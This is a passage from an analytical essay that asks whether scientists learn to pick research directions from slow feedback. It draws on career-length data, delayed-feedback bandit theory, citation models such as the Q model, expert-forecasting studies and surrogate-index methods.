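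We can replace the model's fixed career length with their yearly figures. Suppose everyone in the 2000 cohort had started a direction every two years and waited eight years for each verdict. Then 42% would have stopped publishing by the time the first verdict arrived. The average member would have received about 2.4 verdicts in nineteen years, compared with 5.5 for someone who stayed throughout.

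Researchers disagree about whether careers have become shorter. In *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh found that in astronomy, ecology and robotics, the time it took half of a cohort to leave fell from 35 years in the 1960s to five in the 2010s. But in *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients*, Waaijer, Macaluso and colleagues (2016) found little change in most of the five fields they studied. Among people with American doctorates who published at all, about 40% in astrophysics and genetics kept publishing for more than twenty years, compared with about 20% in chemistry.

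The two studies probably reach different results because they follow different people. Author lists include technicians and undergraduates, while Waaijer and colleagues included only people with doctorates. Milojević and colleagues also report that the share of scientists who never lead a paper rose from 25% to 60%. Many of these people may never choose a research direction, so their short careers are weak evidence about the careers of those who do. People who stop publishing may also keep learning in industry, but databases of papers wouldn't record that.

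A snapshot of working scientists can make careers look even shorter, because a growing field always has many beginners. Half of the astronomers who published in 2025 had been publishing for seven years or less, which Knödlseder attributes to the field's growth of 4.3% a year.

The table applies the model to a fast field, machine learning, and a slow one, drug development. Testing an idea in machine learning often takes months, so the table allows one year for each direction. For drug development it uses 20 years, the time the antipsychotic olanzapine took to come into national use in Britain. The rates of new directions are assumptions. The ten-year career is roughly the median for the 2000 cohort.

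| | Machine learning | Marta's delay | Drug development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in years | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| New directions a year | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Directions in flight | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Verdicts in a 35-year career | 68 | 13.5 | 3 |
| Depth in a 35-year career | 35 | 4 | 1 |
| Verdicts in a 10-year career | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Depth in a 10-year career | 10 | 1 | 0 |

A machine-learning researcher can receive more verdicts in ten years than a chemist with Marta's delay does in 35. But these verdicts only establish whether an idea works. If the researcher waits four years to see whether others build on each idea, throughput over 35 years is still 62, but depth falls from 35 to eight.

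### How much the verdicts are worth

Suppose a scientist wants to know whether to pursue bold directions or safe ones. One kind succeeds 10% of the time and the other 20%, but she doesn't know which is which. With the same standards as before (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), the number of verdicts she needs on each kind is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.25}{0.01}=196$$

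where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. She needs about 200 of each kind, or nearly 400 in all. At one new direction every two years, that would take almost 800 years.

This standard is too strict for someone who has to choose a direction anyway. With seven verdicts on each kind, the better kind will have more successes 55% of the time, the same number 27% of the time and fewer 17% of the time. If she follows whichever is ahead and tosses a coin when they are level, she will pick the better kind about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But collecting the fourteen verdicts takes her whole career, which leaves her little time to use the answer.

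The verdicts may also be wrong, since luck and funding can disguise both good directions and poor ones. If each verdict has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the apparent gap between the two success rates shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. The number of verdicts needed depends on the square of the gap, so it grows by about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

When successes are rare, this rule is too optimistic. If a fifth of all verdicts are wrong, many failures look like successes, and the apparent success rates become 26% and 32% instead of 10% and 20%. These rates are closer together and noisier. The last column of the table allows for the extra noise.

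| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Needed of each kind, by the rule | Needed of each kind, with the extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 196 | 196 |
| 10% | 306 | 417 |
| 20% | 544 | 893 |
| 30% | 1,225 | 2,254 |

The table assumes that errors are random. If they consistently favour one kind of work, as early citations favour conventional papers over novel ones, more verdicts will not correct them.

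Verdicts also go out of date. A verdict that arrives after eight years shows how good a scientist's choice was under the conditions of eight years ago, and rivals, instruments and funding may all have changed since then. If, for illustration, lessons lose half their value every five years, a lesson that takes eight years to arrive keeps about a third of its value ($2^{-8/5}\approx 0.33$).

We can combine these effects by converting the 13.5 verdicts into an equally useful number of correct, up-to-date ones. A fifth of the verdicts are wrong, so under the rule each is worth 0.36 of a correct one, which leaves 4.9. Ageing reduces this to 1.6, and the extra noise from rare successes reduces it to about one.

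Even this is generous, because it values each verdict on the day it arrives, and verdicts continue to age afterwards. If lessons have a half-life of $h$ years, the total value of all the verdicts she has received so far can never exceed

$$\frac{r\,h}{\ln 2}\,2^{-D/h}=\frac{0.5\times 5}{0.693}\times 0.33\approx 1.2$$

before we allow for errors. She reaches about 80% of this limit by year 20. From then on, new verdicts do little more than replace what the old ones have lost. Under these assumptions, a scientist in year 35 knows hardly more about which directions are currently promising than she did in year 20.

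The same error rate and half-life reduce 68 verdicts to 21 in the fast field, and three verdicts to less than a tenth of one in the slow field. The half-life probably varies between fields too. If lessons in machine learning lose half their value in a year, the 21 becomes 12. A field with fast feedback therefore loses some of its advantage if it also changes quickly.

By this count, the premise holds easily for someone with Marta's delay, and less clearly for someone in machine learning. But the count includes only what scientists learn from the success or failure of their own research directions.

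### What waiting costs in theory

Delay leaves a scientist with fewer verdicts and gives those verdicts time to go out of date. Computer scientists have also studied how much worse a learner does when it must keep choosing before earlier results arrive. They usually work with the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. The learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always picking the best single option.

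Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, analysed two versions of this problem. In the stochastic version, each option's results come from a fixed probability distribution. In the adversarial version, the results can follow any sequence, including the worst one for the learner. They found that delay adds to regret in the stochastic version and multiplies it in the adversarial one.

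The stochastic version is easier because any result from an option is as informative as any other from the same option. Their method stores the results for each option in a queue. When the learner wants to know how an option performs, it takes the next result from the queue, and it doesn't matter which past choice produced it. If the queue is empty, the learner picks that option again until a result arrives. The only extra cost comes from these repeated picks:

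$$\mathbb{E}[R_n]\le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}]+\sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

Here $R_n$ is the regret after $n$ choices, $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is than the best one, and $G_i$ is the largest number of results from option $i$ that are outstanding at once. For a scientist with four directions underway and success rates of 10% and 20%, delay adds at most $0.1\times 4=0.4$ of a success to her regret over her whole career. So if success rates don't change, having too few results is a much bigger problem than waiting for them.

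In the adversarial version, the queue doesn't work because an option's results can depend on when the learner picks it. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of a learning program. Each copy makes a choice and then does nothing until it receives the result. With four results outstanding, they need five copies, and each copy learns from only a fifth of the choices. If regret without delay grows as $\sqrt n$, the total becomes

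$$5\sqrt{n/5}=\sqrt5\,\sqrt n\approx 2.2\sqrt n$$

They couldn't prove that bandit learners must pay this multiplied cost, and later researchers found better methods. As Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, explain, the best achievable regret in the adversarial version is now known to grow roughly as

$$\sqrt{Kn}+\sqrt{dn}$$

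where $K$ is the number of options and $d$ is a constant delay, measured in choices. Delay therefore adds to regret in this version too, but the addition keeps growing. Four times as many choices double it, while in the stochastic version it stays the same. Schlisselberg and colleagues also built a learner that does nearly as well as possible in either version without knowing which one it faces. It starts by assuming that the world is stable and changes its method if the results contradict this.

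#### Which version a research field resembles

A research field doesn't fit either version exactly. Nobody arranges results to defeat Marta, but the promise of a direction changes over time. Regret in both versions is also measured against the best *single* option, and in a changing field the best option in year 0 may not be the best in year 20.

Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, show that a learner has to wait through the delay again after each abrupt change in the world. If the world changes about as often as results arrive, each result is obsolete by the time the learner sees it, and learning from final results becomes impossible.

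Marta's choice between families of electrolyte is close to this case. If lessons about which materials are promising lose half their value in five years, an eight-year delay is longer than the time the field takes to change. Other lessons last much longer. In thirty years, it will probably still be a good idea to check whether a material survives humid air before planning a whole project around it. The stochastic version describes such lessons better, and in that version the delay matters little. So a scientist may slowly get good at avoiding bad projects without getting any better at picking the next important topic.

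Vernade and colleagues show that early signals can make learning possible again if their relationship to the final outcome is stable. In their example, fashion changes which books people download from a website, but the chance that someone who downloads a book will read it stays the same, so the website can learn from downloads immediately. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Delayed Bandits* that if the relationship can change arbitrarily, a learner with early signals does no better, up to logarithmic factors, than one without them.

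#### Following old directions

The theory so far assumes that the learner eventually sees every result, but a busy scientist may lose track of her old research directions. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, studied learners that can follow only a limited number of pending choices and never see the results of the others. When the delay is long and constant, the number they need to follow depends on how many options they have, not on the length of the delay. Marta could therefore ignore some of her old directions and still learn almost as well, provided she follows the others until their results arrive.

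A low depth also matters less than one might expect for some problems. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) studies learners that receive their results in a few large groups, as investigators do in clinical trials. It reports that a learner making $n$ choices needs only about $\log\log n$ groups to come close to the best possible worst-case regret. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) traces this result to earlier work on penalties for switching between options. $\log\log n$ grows extremely slowly and is about 2.6 for a million choices, although the exact number of groups also depends on a constant.

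If Marta only had to find the best option on a fixed list, a depth of four might therefore be enough, provided that each group contained plenty of verdicts. But in research the list changes. Many of the directions open to her in year 16 will exist only because somebody followed up a result from year 8, so no amount of parallel work in year 0 could have tested them. Depth does limit discoveries that build on each other in this way.

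### What the count leaves out

The calculation treats every direction as a success or a failure, but scientists usually know more than that. Suppose a success is any direction that scores above some threshold, and that scores for both kinds of direction follow bell curves of equal width. Success rates of 10% and 20% then mean that the average scores are 0.44 standard deviations apart. To detect that difference from the scores themselves, a scientist needs

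$$n\approx\frac{2\times 7.84}{0.44^2}\approx 81$$

verdicts on each kind instead of 196. A graded verdict is thus worth about 2.4 simple ones, which raises 13.5 verdicts to the equivalent of about 33. Real outcomes may not behave so neatly. Citation counts, for example, are much too uneven to follow a bell curve, although their logarithms may come closer.

The model also assumes that scientists begin with no idea which kind of direction is better. To pick the better kind 80% of the time from her own verdicts, a scientist would need about 18 on each kind, or 36 in total. If her adviser has already taught her enough to choose that well, she starts with the equivalent of those 36 verdicts, more than two and a half times as many as she will collect in her career. Some of the adviser's knowledge will be out of date, but even half of it would be worth more than all her own verdicts.

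Marta can also learn from directions she never pursued. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah recommends noticing when other people try an idea you have had and comparing the result with what you expected. If other groups try five of Marta's ideas for every one she pursues, her throughput at one new direction every two years rises from 13.5 to 81. That is half of the 162 verdicts she needs to meet the strict standard with graded scores, before allowing for errors and ageing.

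Other groups' results take just as long to arrive, so they don't increase depth. They are also harder for Marta to interpret, because those groups differ from hers and may not publish their failures. She would also have to write down her expectations in advance, or she could easily persuade herself later that she had always known which ideas would work.

Finally, each direction contains many smaller choices. At two experiments a week, Marta's group will run about 3,500 in 35 years. If she learned 0.4% as much about choosing directions from each experiment as she does from a verdict, she would learn as much from all the experiments as from all 13.5 verdicts. Some lessons probably carry over, such as which measurements tend to be misleading and which kinds of synthesis take longer than planned. But she can't learn from any of the experiments whether other chemists will want the material.

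## Whether scientists choose better as they gain experience

The fourth premise of the argument from slow feedback is that scientists learn to choose research directions mainly by seeing how their own past choices turned out. If that is true, and they learn much this way, their later papers should do better than their earlier ones, because a scientist has usually seen no outcomes by year 3 but has seen several by year 30.

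### When the most-cited paper comes

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least twenty years, with ten or more papers and at least one every five years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years, then noted where each physicist's most-cited paper came in the order of their papers.

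For a physicist with fifty papers, the most-cited one was as likely to be the first as the 25th or the last. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper within twenty years of their first. To find out why, the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers. The most-cited paper came at the same time in the shuffled careers as in the real ones, so its timing depends on when physicists publish the most papers, not on when their papers are better. Their papers also didn't improve in the years before their biggest success, or stay better after it.

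This test would probably have detected even a 10% improvement. Suppose a physicist's last 25 papers typically receive 10% more citations than the first 25. Given how much citation counts vary among one person's papers, the most-cited paper would then fall in the second half of the sequence about 56% of the time, rather than 50%. With a 50% gain, it would do so about 73% of the time. The random error in such a share is about one percentage point for nearly 2,900 careers. The rule also held in six other disciplines.

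### A personal factor and a lucky draw

The physicists did differ consistently from one another. If every paper were a ticket in the same lottery, people who had published equally often would have similar records, and they don't. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed what they call the Q model:

$$c_{10}=Q_i\,p$$

Here $c_{10}$ is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years, and $Q_i$ is a personal factor that stays the same for all of scientist $i$'s papers. The last term, $p$, is the potential of the project, which the scientist draws at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone. In the physicists' data, the natural logarithm of $p$ has a mean of 0.92 and a variance of 0.93. The natural logarithm of $Q$ has a mean of 0.93 and a variance of 0.21, so a $Q$ of 2.5 is typical. The table uses these figures to calculate how many citations a paper would receive.

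| Personal factor | Typical project | Luck one standard deviation above average | Luck two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q=1.2$ | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| $Q=2.5$ | 6 | 16 | 43 |
| $Q=10$ | 25 | 66 | 173 |

A very successful paper needs both a high $Q$ and a lucky draw, and writing more papers does little to make up for a low $Q$. According to the model, a physicist with a $Q$ of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while a physicist with a $Q$ of 10 can expect the best of 100 papers to have 250 citations.

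To see whether $Q$ changes with experience, Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately for the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95.1% of them, the difference between the two estimates was within the range expected if their papers had come in random order. The test is weak for any one physicist, because with 25 papers in each half, luck alone can make the estimates differ by a factor of about 1.7, enough to hide a 50% improvement. It is better at detecting changes across the group. If half the physicists had improved by 50% and the rest had declined by a third, about a third of all the physicists would have fallen outside the expected range, rather than one in twenty.

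Data on American biomedical researchers suggest a similar mixture of stability and luck. *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, which introduces a citation measure adjusted for field, compares investigators' scores for 2003–2006 with their scores for 2007–2010 and reports a correlation of 0.61. The physicists' variances predict a correlation of about 0.64 between two averages of eight papers each, but the two groups differ enough that the close match may be partly a coincidence. Of the investigators who began in the top fifth, 47% had dropped out of it by the second period, though someone can fall a long way in the rankings without becoming worse at research.

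The model from Sinatra and colleagues can't show whether some scientists choose better research directions than others. They describe scientists as picking projects at random from a common pool and then making more or less of them, which would mean that nobody has research taste. But a scientist who regularly picks better problems will have more citations per paper, and so a higher $Q$. $Q$ may therefore include taste, along with skill at the bench, a good institution and a famous name.

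Whatever $Q$ includes seems to be present early in a career. When the researchers estimated $Q$ from the beginning of a career, it identified Nobel laureates more accurately than any other measure they tried. This counts against the idea that scientists choose better as they gain experience. If taste is part of $Q$, and $Q$ hardly changes, scientists acquire most of their taste before they have received much feedback on research directions they chose themselves, perhaps from advisers or during their training.

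### Luck, talent and fame

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, used the same model to measure how much of the variation in success comes from luck. They defined luck's share as

$$R=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_Q^2}$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$ are the variances of the logarithms of $p$ and $Q$. Among 1.2 million scientists, luck's share ranged from 51.7% in theoretical computer science to 55.5% in astronomy. The range was similar for film directors, musicians and novelists.

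The variances for the original sample of physicists imply a much higher share for luck, $0.93/(0.93+0.21)$, or about 82%. Part of the gap may come from how the sample was chosen. People who have all published for twenty years in the same few journals tend to resemble one another, which leaves less variation for $Q$ to explain.

The model treats everything that varies among one person's papers as luck, including the person's choices, so neither figure measures luck in the ordinary sense. If Marta chooses well in year 3 and badly in year 6, the difference goes into $p$. Luck that lasts a whole career goes into $Q$ instead.

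Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that $Q$ could consist entirely of such lasting luck. His earlier work on misprints in reference lists suggested that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' lists. In his simulation, 1,000 equally talented scientists publish 25 papers each and first receive citations at random. In every later round, 90% of new citations are copies of old ones and 10% are self-citations. A citation is more likely to be copied if the cited author already has many. After twenty rounds, which represent ten years, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most successful papers in more than half of the simulations. This would happen only about 0.2% of the time if success were purely random.

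Simkin also found an error in how Sinatra and colleagues had calculated one prediction of the pure-luck model. When he applied the correct method to his simulated data, the Q model still fitted better, but by a much smaller margin.

Simkin's simulation shows that a stable $Q$ doesn't have to reflect talent, but it is less convincing as an account of real careers. All 25 of a scientist's papers appear at once, so the simulation can't show whether later papers do better than earlier ones. Real scientists become better known as they go on, and if fame were the main cause of citations, their later papers should have an advantage. They don't, so either fame matters less than Simkin suggests or it hides a decline in the papers themselves. Simkin doesn't think that citations are random either. He notes that 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are among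 the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians, which chance can't explain.

### Hot streaks

A model with a constant $Q$ is too simple. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied 20,040 scientists and found that a scientist's best papers tend to come close together. The top two were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be in random order. The pattern fits a model in which a scientist works at a normal level, rises to a higher one for a few years and then drops back.

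About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and 68% of those had only one. Streaks most often lasted about 3.7 years, and the scientists didn't publish more papers than usual during them. The streaks began at random points in the sequence of papers, which is why the single best paper also seems to come at a random time.

Such a streak lasts about as long as a research direction. One plausible explanation, which Liu and colleagues also raise, is that a scientist comes across a very good idea and gets several papers out of it. In that case the choice of direction makes a large difference, but scientists don't learn to repeat their good choices. The feedback delay may be part of the reason. Marta waited eight years for her verdict, so she couldn't have been sure of a 3.7-year streak until after it had ended.

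After the streak, most scientists return almost to the level where they started. If they had learned something general from it, we would expect them to stay at the higher level.

### Before and after tenure

The random impact rule fails for one large group of scientists. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 faculty members at American universities for five years before and after they received tenure, a permanent post. The faculty members' most-cited papers, adjusted for field and year, tended to come before tenure. The researchers applied the same test to several groups of scientists outside the tenure system and found that those scientists' most-cited papers came at random.

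The share of papers that reached the most-cited 5% of their subfield also fell after tenure, while the work became more novel. About two thirds of the faculty took up at least one new topic within five years, and about a third dropped an old one, but almost nobody dropped all their earlier topics.

Tripodi and colleagues showed that the changes in professors' work follow the date of tenure, not the number of years since the doctorate, so changing incentives are a better explanation than age or a sudden loss of skill at choosing problems. Once a scientist has tenure, she has less need for papers that colleagues will cite soon and can take on problems that may fail. Highly novel papers also take about four years to overtake ordinary ones in citations, so some work done after tenure may at first look worse than it is.

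A scientist's citations depend on what she is trying to achieve as well as on how well she judges problems, and her aims can change in a single year. A flat citation record therefore doesn't by itself show that her judgment has stayed the same.

### Learning from rejected grant applications

Some scientists do improve with repeated attempts when the feedback is faster. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined 776,721 applications that 139,091 investigators submitted for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health between 1985 and 2015. They compared investigators who eventually won a grant after a series of failures with those who failed and then did not apply again for at least five years.

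The two groups started with similar scores and failed about equally often, so the winners had not simply persisted for longer. The winners' last failed application was clearly better than their first, while the others showed no such improvement. At the second attempt, the winners' gain fell just short of the usual standard of significance ($p=0.093$). The winners also reapplied faster after each successive rejection, and this difference between the groups was visible by the second failure.

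Yin and colleagues explain the split with a model in which an application has many parts, such as a budget and preliminary data. For each part, the applicant either reuses the best version from the last $k$ attempts or writes a new one, whose quality is random. If the best version scores $x$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of writing a new one is

$$(1-x)^{\alpha}$$

so applicants mostly leave good parts alone. A smaller $\alpha$ means that they tinker more. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, they rewrite a part that scores 0.91 about 30% of the time, compared with 9% when $\alpha=1$.

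In this model, applicants keep improving only if $k$ is greater than $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, someone who draws on only the previous attempt ($k=1$) soon stops improving, because they lose good versions as fast as they produce them. Someone who draws on the last three ($k=3$) improves as quickly as someone who remembers every attempt. So two similar people can have very different results because one looks back slightly further.

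The researchers grouped people by how they ended up, so the winners may have had other advantages, such as better colleagues to read their drafts. Still, the result suggests that an average can hide that some people learn while others stagnate. Grant applications are also much easier to learn from than research directions, because the applicant gets a score and can try again, reusing most of the old application.

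### Moving to a new field

Experience in one field may be of limited use in another. In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the impact of scientists' work falls as they move further from what they did before, which they call the pivot penalty. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praises the data but objects that the timing of rewards and changing preferences at journals could explain some of the penalty. The reviewer also questions the use of journals, rather than fields, to measure how far a scientist has moved.

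Lost reputation and contacts may not fully explain the penalty for changing fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a similar penalty in admissions to doctoral programmes, where applicants have little reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty. Students who were admitted after switching were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so the penalty is probably not just prejudice. However, less training in the field would explain the lower graduation rate just as well as poor judgement would.

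The pivot penalty is indirect evidence that scientists learn something from experience. If they learned nothing from years in a field, they would lose only their reputation and contacts by leaving it. But they may learn only narrow things, such as which measurements to trust and which questions others in the field want answered.

Breadth also seems to hurt scientists less as they gain experience. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* finds that papers receive about 25% more citations when their author's specialisation rises by one standard deviation, but that this benefit shrinks over a career. Zeng and colleagues found that frequent topic switching is linked to low output among early-career physicists, but that later on the most productive physicists switch more than average. Senior scientists may have learned how to enter a new area, or they may just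 have the money and students to work in several at once.

### How learning could stay hidden

A flat record is what we would see if scientists learned nothing, but learning could also produce one if something else cancelled its benefits.

One possibility is that rising ambition hides learning. Suppose Marta starts with problems that an average chemist would solve half the time, and solves half of them. Twenty years later she attempts problems that an average chemist would solve only 30% of the time, and still solves half. Her success rate hasn't changed, but her judgement or her skill has improved. Solving harder problems ought to bring more citations, so ambition can hide learning only if citations don't fully reward difficulty. Novel papers are slow to gather citations, which suggests that citations often don't fully reward difficulty, at least for the first few years.

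Declining energy could also offset better judgement, but the evidence for a decline is mixed. *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* shows that professors' output rises until about 50 and then, among those still active in research, stays level until retirement. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a general loss of energy, but a professor with a large group can publish as much as ever while giving each project less attention.

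The field may also change. If a scientist's old lessons lose their value as fast as she learns new ones, as in the calculation of how many learning loops fit into a career, her record would stay flat while she kept learning and would fall if she stopped.

The choice of whom to study may also hide improvement. The 2,887 physicists were about 1.2% of the 236,884 in the database, and all had lasted at least twenty years. Sinatra and colleagues found that scientists whose first papers did well were slightly more likely to stay in research. The early papers of those who stayed were therefore probably luckier than average, so their later papers would have to be better just to have the same impact. Selection can't fully explain the lack of visible improvement, because the random impact rule also held when the researchers included everyone. But people who left after three papers had little opportunity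 to show improvement.

Finally, the choice of direction is only one influence on how often a paper is cited. In the earlier model with ten equal decisions, where luck explained half the variance, the correlation between any one decision and the outcome was 0.22. If a scientist's choices improved by one standard deviation between the first and second halves of her career, her most-cited paper would come in the second half about 62% of the time. If they improved by only a tenth of that, the figure would be about 51%, too close to 50% for Sinatra and colleagues to detect. Their data therefore make a large improvement in taste unlikely, unless something else cancelled it, but can't rule out a small one. Most scientists receive only a handful of verdicts on their choices, so we should expect no more than a small improvement.

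### What experts can and can't predict

Research on expertise gives a separate reason to doubt that experience alone improves these choices. Kahneman and Klein argue that reliable intuition requires a predictable environment and prompt feedback. They note that even a predictable environment can involve a lot of luck. In poker, for example, the better move improves a player's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. They contrast this with predicting the price of a single share or long-term political events, where people can learn almost nothing that would make their intuition reliable.

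Choosing a research direction may be like poker, where people can develop expertise even though luck plays a large role. But a poker player sees the result of a hand within minutes and can play thousands of hands a year.

*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) recounts Robin Hogarth's standard example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. A meteorologist knows a lot about how weather systems develop, has current data and soon finds out whether the forecast was right. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer later added that people learn in one setting and apply what they have learned in another, and that an environment is kind when the two settings match. Marta's settings match poorly because she has to make her next choice eight years after the one she learns from.

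If these accounts are right, senior scientists should be no better than junior ones at predicting results in fields where feedback is poor. Scoring people's predictions about whole research directions would take decades, but economists have scored predictions about the results of experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. They were divided into groups with different incentives, including various rates of pay and non-financial encouragement. The researchers showed 208 academic experts the results for three of the groups and asked them to predict the average number of presses in each of the other fifteen.

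The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. But experts with more citations, higher academic rank, or experience with this kind of experiment were no more accurate than the others, and neither were those in the most relevant field. As a group, the experts predicted the numbers better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. Ranking is more important for a scientist deciding what to work on, because she has to pick the best option but doesn't need to know exactly how well it will do.

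One key-pressing experiment is limited evidence, but a far larger collection of forecasts produced similar results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had produced results. On average, people overestimated the size of the effects, although their average forecast was again a good guide to the real effect. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

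*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reaches a harsher conclusion, stated in its title, from five forecasting studies, including DellaVigna and Pope's. The scientists may still have known something, since a simple rule can be hard to beat when most effects are small, but the result suggests that their years of experience added little to such a rule.

All of this evidence comes from the social sciences, where experiments may be less predictable than in chemistry. The Social Science Prediction Platform describes a randomised trial in biomedicine, registered in December 2025. The trial tests whether reviewers who know a project's subject well predict its outcome better than other reviewers from the same field.

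Experience hardly seems to help scientists predict experiments, though we might expect it to help more there than in judging directions. Predicting an experiment is also easier, because the result comes within months and nobody has to decide whether it was important. But rank and citations are poor measures of practice at prediction. A professor may have read thousands of results without ever writing down a guess first, and so may have had little feedback on her forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly was more accurate than other forecasters, but people who came back to make more forecasts weren't more accurate in general. The panel may have improved with practice, or its members may have been better from the start.

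## Learning from early signals before the verdict arrives

Hardly any scientist waits eight years before drawing conclusions. Marta had a good pilot sample after four months, a favourable referee soon afterwards and her first citations by year 4. The main objection to the premise that scientists learn to choose directions mainly from completed loops is that they may learn from early signals like these instead. Suppose Marta had a fully reliable signal one year after each choice. If she started a new direction every two years, she would learn how 17 of them turned out in a 35-year career, compared with 13 if she waited for verdicts. Depth would increase much more, because each of the 17 choices could build on the one before, whereas with verdicts only four could.

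Real signals are less reliable, and a signal can correlate with the verdict and still be useless for judging a choice. If famous authors get more citations both early and late, Marta's first-year citation count may reflect her fame more than her choice of the sulphides.

### When a signal can stand in for the outcome

Economists have the same difficulty with job training and schooling, whose effects on people's working lives take many years to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows when short-term results can replace long-term ones. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and everyone's early results, but not their long-term outcomes. The second records people's early results and long-term outcomes, but not whether they received the treatment.

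From the second set, the analyst estimates the surrogate index, which is the late outcome to expect from someone with given early signals and a given background:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

Here $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ the early signals and $X$ the background, such as age or past earnings. The analyst then uses the index to forecast an outcome for everyone in the experiment. If chance decided who received the treatment, its long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average forecasts:

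$$\tau=\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid W=1]-\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid W=0]$$

where $W$ is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the rest.

This works under three assumptions. The two groups must be alike apart from the treatment, at least after the analyst adjusts for background (unconfoundedness). The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early signals, so that knowing who received it adds nothing to a forecast based on those signals (surrogacy). The signals must also predict the late outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the other records (comparability). Athey and colleagues prove that the two sets of records alone aren't enough to test whether all three assumptions hold.

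They tested the method on a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In the late 1980s, an experiment in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the later Riverside data aside and tried to recover that figure from the first few quarters of data, using an index they had built from 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the effect so far will last.

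| Quarters of data | Naive estimate, in points | Surrogate index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was nearly twice as large as it should have been. The programme had pushed people into jobs quickly, and the control group later caught up. The index allowed for this because the other records showed how much an early job usually contributes to later employment.

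The index failed with one quarter of data because most of the effect had not yet shown up in the signals. When Athey and colleagues tested this directly, the programme added 5.2 points to long-term employment beyond what the first quarter's signals could explain. Together with the index's estimate of 1.1 points, that makes 6.3, almost the whole effect. With six quarters of data, the unexplained part fell to 0.4 points. The comparability assumption held less well, because Riverside's long-term employment was about a point lower than the same signals implied elsewhere, a small but statistically clear difference.

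However, the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had nine years of results to compare against. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The researchers propose building a library of indices that have already matched long-term results, so that later studies can reuse them.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success with a business's revenue over 18 months. After the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. But policies chosen using only the revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies run such tests, calls a short-run effect on a metric an "autosurrogate" when analysts treat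 it as an estimate of the long-run effect on the same metric. Marta treats her early citations the same way when she reads the nine from her first year as a small version of the final count.

### How a good signal can point the wrong way

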